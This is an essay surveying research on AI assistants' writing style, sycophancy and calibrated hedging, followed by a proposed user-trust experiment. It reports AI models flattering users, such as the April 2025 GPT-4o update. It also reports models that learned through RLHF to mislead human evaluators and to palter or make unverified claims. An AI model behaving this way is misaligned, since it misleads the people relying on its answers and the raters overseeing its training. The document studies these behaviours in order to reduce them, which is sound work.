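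According to the same account, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

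Several things could explain why test users liked a version that the public rejected. Praise may please people the first few times and annoy them by the fiftieth, much as Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest for overused phrases. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most people enjoyed the compliments. Or the test may have measured the wrong thing, since OpenAI says it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, none of which shows whether people believed the answers. The company published no figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

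### The colder replacement of August 2025

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that the company advertised lower rates of hallucination, but many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) quotes users who called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" under the hashtag #keep4o.

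In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user complained that GPT-5 ignored people's emotions and concluded, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

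Besides finding GPT-5 cold, users told OpenAI that it had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. One person in Lai's sample described the switch as "like meeting a new person". A new model would have had these problems even if it had been as warm as GPT-4o.

Later events provide weak evidence on whether users disliked the new model's coldness or missed what they were used to. OpenAI considered the complaints about warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose among several tones. Fortune (2026) reports that some people were still campaigning for GPT-4o in February 2026 because they didn't feel the same rapport with GPT-5.2. That suggests they missed a particular companion and not just a warm tone. However, the newer models also had more safeguards against the kind of relationship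 these users wanted, so tone wasn't the only difference.

A wider sample of users had more practical complaints. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after each major model release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points. Complaints about lost features, the forced upgrade, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour grew the most. Many of these faded after GPT-5.1, but more because anger declined than because enthusiasm grew.

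*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found 1,332 posts on the main ChatGPT forum that complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 30.5% involved therapy, companionship or another emotional use. Such uses make up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations, so they were overrepresented among the complaints, but as many as two-thirds of the complaints may have had other causes.

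Users did write about trust, though often about trust in OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts from the campaign by theme and counted 8,787 about the company's response and whether users trusted it, slightly more than the 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o. One user in Lai's sample told Sam Altman that removing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". That user may still have believed GPT-5's answers about tax or history as much as before.

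Accusations of dishonesty against the new models were less prominent, and the clearest one concerned feelings. "Every model can say, 'I love you.' But most are just saying it", wrote a GPT-4o user whom Fortune quotes. This is a judgement of perceived sincerity, based on how the old model made the user feel. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o meant the words any more than its successors did, so its warm manner seems to have led this user to trust it more than was justified.

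Some users also complained about accuracy. An English comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) objected that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". Someone who misses the old version's manner may notice such errors more readily, but the objection would be fair whatever the model's tone.

OpenAI gave more weight to style in its own explanation, saying that it brought GPT-4o back partly because some paying users preferred its "conversational style and warmth" (quoted in ITPro). In January 2026 the company also made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, according to its release notes. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT a week later, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it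 themselves.

Users objected in April to an assistant that was too warm and in August to one that was too cold. These objections may have come from different people, but one person could hold both without contradiction, wanting an assistant that is kind about a bad business plan and still says the plan is bad.

### Distrust and continued use

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 24% use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But people can use chatbots often without fully trusting the answers. In the study of emotional support, all 24 participants used AI at least weekly, yet 13 worried about misleading or inappropriate replies, and one did "not 100% trust" the replies.

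People can have good reason to keep using a source they distrust. Suppose that asking an assistant takes 1 minute, checking its answer takes 2, and finding the answer without help takes 10. A careful user checks every answer and starts again without the assistant whenever it is wrong:

**expected time = 1 + 2 + (chance that the answer is wrong × 10)**

If the user thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time, the expected time is 5 minutes. At 40%, it is 9 minutes, which is still less than the 10 minutes needed without the assistant. The assistant wastes the user's time only below 30%. A style that halved this person's trust from 80% to 40% would therefore not show up in usage figures, though it might affect how carefully the person checked the answers.

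Use can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust or style, such as a lower price, an employer's instructions or an assistant built into a search engine. Survey questions about trust have a different weakness. When asked whether they trust chatbots, people may think of an error they once caught, their privacy, or the companies and their owners, so identical responses may mean different things. Respondents also haven't compared the same AI answer in two styles.

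Some surveys ask about writing style, but only about people's own writing and that of their colleagues. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that professional content creators worry about sounding too much like AI. People who fear being judged may overestimate how harshly others judge them. People who write for a living also have more to lose than most if readers suspect them of using AI.

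The website Omni Calculator surveyed 921 American workers in June 2026. HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* reports that a quarter of those who used AI for workplace messages felt their writing no longer sounded like them, and nearly a third of all respondents had caught themselves writing in an "AI style" without any AI tool. Companies often publish such surveys to get attention, and people are poor judges of where their habits come from. But if many workers really are picking up the style, it will become a less reliable sign that AI wrote a message, and more people will be wrongly suspected of using AI.

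## Training an assistant to be honest or to sound honest

Raters can't see whether an assistant believes what it writes. If a developer asks them to reward sincerity, they can only reward its signs, such as frank phrases, modest hedges and a plain tone. Suppose a shop's assistant has no information on whether a camera is waterproof, and raters who can't check give three possible replies these made-up scores out of 5:

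| Reply | Matches the assistant's information? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know. The listing doesn't mention it." | Yes | 3.0 |
| "Yes, it's waterproof." | No | 4.2 |
| "I'll be honest with you, I think it's waterproof." | No | 4.5 |

Preference training would push the assistant towards the third reply. The frank opening and the modest "I think" add 0.3 points and are easy to produce, while admitting ignorance loses 1.2 points because it disappoints the shopper. Raters who could read the listing would probably reverse the ranking.

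*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, to models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. People then had only three to ten minutes to judge each result. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

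People with more time might have caught more of the errors. The result also doesn't show whether the models were dishonest, since a model can argue well for a wrong answer without having any information that the answer is wrong. Later researchers studied this by estimating what a model believes and comparing it with what the model claims.

### Machine Bullshit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. They give a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it puts on "true" as its belief. They then record whether the model claims, in its normal reply, that the statement is true or false. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the claims follow the beliefs:

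**Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|**

**r = (average belief when claiming "true" − average belief when claiming "false") ÷ standard deviation of beliefs × √(q(1 − q))**

Here *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true, *r* is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that claimed the opposite of each belief would also score 0.01, because the formula drops the minus sign. A low index therefore rules out indifference to the truth but not systematic lying, which makes *r* negative.

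The main experiment used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at satisfying users immediately. The models played a shopping assistant that could see product details, while the shopper could see only prices. Liang and colleagues prepared 1,200 scenarios in three versions each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. For Llama-3-8b, these are the shares of replies that claimed the product had the feature:

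| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so we can calculate how informative a "yes" was to a shopper. Before training, the assistant's information supported 87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 73% of its positive claims. After training, it supported only 39%. Yet more than 80% of replies now received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

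The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues conclude that training left the model's beliefs largely intact but made it less committed to reporting them. This conclusion assumes that the multiple-choice test captures the beliefs behind the model's ordinary replies, which is hard to verify.

They also had a language model look for four kinds of bullshit in the replies. For each kind, they estimated how much its presence changed the value that evaluators got from their purchases, holding the other three constant:

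| Kind | Meaning | Increase after training | Effect on purchases, before | Effect on purchases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, flowery text without substance | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment, such as "many experts say" | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

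Of these, empty rhetoric and weasel words are closest to the corporate part of the house style, but neither did measurable harm after training. Paltering did the most harm. In the paper's example, an assistant asked about the risk of an investment fund replies that the fund has historically produced strong returns, and leaves out the high risks. That reply is true, and it could be written in a plain, friendly style. A developer who removed only the flowery language would leave the paltering in place and might make it harder to notice.

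The purchase estimates are correlations, since nobody assigned the four kinds to replies at random. People also disagreed about what counted as each kind, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the language model matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time. The increases were much smaller on two other sets of questions, at about 8 to 10% for requests to 100 different assistants and 4 to 10% for political topics. The shopping experiment is good evidence that training for satisfaction alone can teach dishonesty, but it is a poor guide to how much dishonesty commercial assistants have learned, partly because their developers also train for accuracy and safety.

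Conflicts of interest had a similar effect without any training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with commercial goals, all four kinds became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One remedy, which the project page for *Machine Bullshit* calls hindsight simulation, is to have a model simulate the outcome of a conversation and show it to raters before they score the answer. A rater who learned that the camera had died in a swimming pool would no longer reward the confident "yes". *Machine Bullshit* reports that this method greatly reduced the problem. Raters also don't have to guess whether an answer is sincere, although the simulation can only show consequences that the model can predict.

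### How a warm tone changes the answer

Training meant to change only an assistant's tone can also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly. The warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks, according to the University of Oxford. Models trained in the same way to sound cold did not deteriorate like this, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the errors.

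Warmth training did more damage when the user stated a false belief. In a regression that controlled for model family and question set, its coefficient was 0.220 in those cases and 0.106 for the original questions. A likely reason is that warmth and agreement often occur together in the text models learn from, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. *Nature* published the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, in which warmth "can reduce accuracy".

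Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a similar effect from a prompt alone and a way to avoid most of it. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged a case twice, once in the poster's own words and once in a neutral version about "Person A". The researchers then calculated:

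**deference = share of cases with a softer verdict for the poster's own version + ½ × share with the same verdict**

A model that is equally strict with both versions scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 at first, meaning its verdicts were softer on "Person A" slightly more often than on the user, by 6 percentage points. After an instruction to show more openness to the user's point of view, it scored 0.56, meaning its verdicts were softer on the user more often, by 12 points. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.7 Flash moved from 0.49 to 0.54.

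In the alternative method, each model wrote its normal reply first and then revised the wording while keeping its judgement. Both models sounded far more open, by 1.4 and 2.1 standard deviations of the variation among human comments, but their deference scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. Settling the content before the tone seems to have kept the tone from influencing the verdict. Isley and colleagues tested this on 200 posts and didn't train any models. A developer could use the revised replies as training examples, but the warmth experiment is a reason to check the resulting model's judgement again.

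### Fitting the words to the accuracy

Developers can also try to make an assistant's hedges informative. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, present a method that rewrites finished answers so that they sound as certain as they should:

1. The model answers the same question 20 times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of them agree, the raw confidence is 90%.
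2. A formula corrects the raw figure, using questions whose answers the researchers know.
3. Software looks up hedges that readers would take to mean roughly the corrected figure.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of the five closest matches.

The correction in the second step works on log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

**logit(corrected confidence) = w × logit(raw confidence) + b**

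The researchers fit *w* and *b* to the known answers. If *w* were 0.5 and *b* were −0.5, a raw confidence of 90% would become 65%, and "It's 146" might become "It's probably 146".

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. The gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45 to 59%. When the formula came from a different set of questions, the improvement ranged from 30 to 62%. Telling a model to hedge worked less well. In most cases, the improvements were also smaller when the raw confidence came from the answer's own wording or from the word-by-word probabilities of the 20 answers.

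These tests used three small language models as readers. The researchers compared the models with human ratings of hedged statements, but nobody has shown that people who read the rewritten answers make better decisions. They might not, since Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's wording to its confidence helped people judge its answers but did not improve their own choices.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a discrimination gap. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and writes "probably" in every answer, which readers take to mean 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its readers trust right and wrong answers equally. The correction formula can't fix this, because as long as *w* is positive it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Only a better estimate in the first step can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, which may be why counting how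 many of the 20 answers agreed usually worked best. The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues showed that hedges can do readers more harm than good when they often fall on correct answers.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. Because people interpret the same hedge differently, the measure penalises a misleading phrase more heavily when readers agree on what it means. In one comparison, wrong answers scored 2.93 when the simulated readers consistently took them as confident, and 0.49 when the readers interpreted the wording less consistently and as somewhat less confident. Very ambiguous wording gets a penalty close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so using the measure alone as a training reward could encourage evasive wording.

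### Hedging as good manners

People also hedge to be polite. Isley and colleagues measure "conversational receptiveness", the degree to which someone's wording shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A language model grades ten features of a reply from 0 to 4, and a formula combines the grades with weights that the researchers estimated from human ratings of 2,860 texts. The total starts at −0.470, and each extra point on a feature changes it by a fixed amount:

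| Feature | Change per point |
|---|---|
| Inviting the other person to say more | +0.179 |
| Acknowledging their perspective | +0.130 |
| Emphasising agreement | +0.117 |
| Hedging | +0.107 |
| Stating a positive goal | +0.042 |
| Open disagreement, such as "I disagree" | −0.084 |
| Direct rejection, such as "That's not true" | −0.103 |
| Dismissive words, such as "just" in "You're just overreacting" | −0.118 |
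| Confrontational questions | −0.122 |
| Hostility or contempt | −0.351 |

A hedge raises this score however certain the speaker is. Calibration rewards a hedge only when the speaker has some doubt. Suppose a user insists that Saturn has 146 moons, and the assistant can choose between three replies:

- **Blunt:** "That's incorrect. Saturn has 293 confirmed moons."
- **Hedged:** "I can see why you'd say 146, but I think it might be 293 now."
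- **Direct but courteous:** "I can see why you'd say 146, which was right until March 2025. It's now 293."

Say the grader gives the blunt reply 3 for rejection and 2 for disagreement, the hedged one 3 for hedging and 3 for acknowledgement, and the courteous one 3 for acknowledgement only. Say also that readers take the hedged reply to mean 65% confidence and the other two to mean 95%. All of these inputs are made up, but the weights are those of Isley and colleagues:

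| Reply | Receptiveness | Calibration error if the assistant is 95% sure | Calibration error if it is 65% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | −0.95 | 0 points | 30 points |
| Hedged | +0.24 | 30 points | 0 points |
| Direct but courteous | −0.08 | 0 points | 30 points |

When the assistant is 65% sure, the hedged reply is the best choice for both receptiveness and calibration. When it is 95% sure, the hedged reply still scores highest on receptiveness, but the two unhedged replies are better calibrated. A developer who rewarded receptiveness alone would teach the assistant to sound doubtful whenever it disagreed with someone, and readers couldn't tell this courtesy from real doubt. The direct but courteous reply acknowledges the user's view and explains the mistake, so it gets most of the gain in receptiveness without implying doubt the assistant doesn't have.

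The receptiveness score also captures what people perceive only imperfectly, as its correlation with human ratings is 0.48. But people do seem to like what it measures. Isley and colleagues asked 200 Americans to compare original replies with more receptive versions that still told the poster they were in the wrong. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a 7-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. For replies by language models, the improvement was only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already polite. Training an assistant to be even more receptive may therefore gain it little approval.

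When the researchers checked that rewritten human comments kept their verdicts, they counted "in the wrong" and a softened version of it as the same. That makes sense for a study of manners, and confidence in a moral verdict can't be checked against measured accuracy. But on a question of fact, the softening could mislead a reader about how sure the assistant is.

Rewarding bluntness would be a mistake too. Isley and colleagues found that common tests for social sycophancy, which rely on signs such as validation and positivity, scored receptive replies worse even when the verdict was unchanged. A developer who trained against those tests could produce an assistant that is less courteous but agrees with users just as often.

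### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to convey more or less confidence than it has. It rules out white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which covers paltering. Claude may frame bad news compassionately, but Anthropic wants it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The company also discourages needless caveats. By these standards, the polite hedge about Saturn's moons would be a fault if Claude were 95% sure, and so would the stock disclaimer in almost any answer.

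OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the document is being reorganised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Another value, care, includes following relevant social norms, so a model has to be tactful as well as honest.

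*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also removed most of its rules on style. In *sharing the latest model spec* (February 2025), OpenAI had described the default manner as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and promised guidance on formatting. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the same version against lying and sycophancy. Expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, the type of instruction that context could override most easily. With fewer written rules about style, the assistant's manner may depend more on its training data and its raters.

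The old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec may differ little in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared them line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version and is exploring new training methods, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites a well-known earlier lapse, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users despite an existing written rule against sycophancy.

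### Should developers change the style?

The argument for changing the house style is that an honest answer doesn't help a reader who dismisses it. If thanks and stock disclaimers make people doubt correct answers, a developer can remove them without changing any facts. The same argument applies to tact, since people in the Reddit experiment expected criticism to be more likely to be heard when it was receptive.

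The argument against removing an odd, recognisable style is that it warns readers, including those who receive the text from somebody else, that a machine wrote it and may have made things up. An assistant that sounded like a sensible friend would still make mistakes, but readers would no longer have that warning.

People who use an assistant directly already know they are talking to an AI, and a style that is the same in every answer doesn't help them decide which answers to check. It can still help if they trust the assistant too much in general, just as random hedges helped people using an unreliable search engine. But the better the assistant, the more good answers such a style would lead them to distrust. People who receive a text from someone else have more reason to want a style that marks it as AI-written, but they are poor at recognising AI writing.

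A more serious objection is that a developer who learns to raise trust in honest answers has also learned to raise trust in dishonest ones. Commercial pressure makes this worse, since writers chose the AI version less often after Röttger and colleagues reduced its exaggeration.

These objections are weaker against some changes than others. Readers lose little when a developer removes greetings, thanks and disclaimers that appear in every answer. Adding "I'll be honest with you" is harder to defend, because the phrase gives readers no reason to trust the answer. Hedges should depend on the model's confidence, regardless of what users prefer. Developers can test whether a particular change helps.

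### A test for a developer

The test would show people the same answers in several styles and find out whether they trust the right ones. A developer could run it like this:

1. Collect questions that the assistant has really answered, half of them correctly and half wrongly. Invented mistakes might be easier or harder to spot than real ones.
2. Rewrite every answer in each style, and have people check that the claims and their stated certainty are the same. Only a style meant to test hedging should change the hedges, and it must base them on the model's own confidence, because a real assistant doesn't know which answers are wrong.
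3. Ask participants for their own answer to each question before they see the assistant's. Each participant then sees each answer in only one style, chosen at random.
4. Record how much they trust the answer, whether they check it, and what they finally decide, with a small payment for being right.
5. Compare the discrimination gap between styles, for trust and for reliance.

The developer would compare the current house style with a plain version, a frank version full of phrases such as "I'll be straight with you", and a plain version with calibrated hedges. These results are invented:

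| Style | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average trust | Trust gap | Relied on correct answers | Relied on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House style | 66 | 50 | 58 | 16 | 70% | 48% |
| Plain | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 74% | 48% |
| Frank | 80 | 72 | 76 | 8 | 86% | 76% |
| Plain with calibrated hedges | 72 | 44 | 58 | 28 | 74% | 38% |

The frank style raises average trust 18 points above the house style, but it raises trust in wrong answers by 22 points and in correct ones by only 14, which halves the gap between the two. Calibrated hedges leave average trust unchanged but produce the widest gap of the four styles. A developer who looked only at average trust would therefore choose the frank style and see no benefit in the hedges.

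Half of the answers in the test are wrong, so the developer has to adjust the results to the assistant's real error rate. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. For every 100 answers, switching from the house style to the frank one would have these effects:

- **extra correct answers relied on:** 90 × (0.86 − 0.70) = 14.4
- **extra wrong answers relied on:** 10 × (0.76 − 0.48) = 2.8

The frank style would do more good than harm as long as relying on a wrong answer does less than about 5 times (14.4 ÷ 2.8) as much harm as relying on a correct one does good. That may be true of trivia but probably not of drug doses. If the assistant were right only 60% of the time, people would rely on 9.6 more correct answers and 11.2 more wrong ones, so the frank style would do net harm even if a wrong answer did only as much harm as a correct one did good. A narrower gap can therefore be worth accepting when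 an assistant is very accurate and its mistakes do little harm. The calibrated hedges don't require this trade-off in this example, because at 90% accuracy they lead people to rely on 3.6 more correct answers and one fewer wrong one.

The test needs many participants. With 400 who each judge 20 answers, every style gets 1,000 judgements of correct answers and 1,000 of wrong ones. The difference between two styles' gaps in reliance then has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish the frank style, with a gap of 10 points, from the house style, with 22, but not the house style from the plain style, with 26. The real margin would be wider, because one person's judgements tend to be similar and some answers are more convincing than others in any style.

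The test uses answers fixed in advance, so it shows how a style affects readers but not how training for that style affects the assistant. After training a model to write in the style that did best in the test, the developer would need to measure its accuracy again and compare its claims with its beliefs, as Ren and colleagues and Liang and colleagues did. A test with fixed answers would not have revealed the errors of the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because those errors appeared only when the models wrote their own answers.
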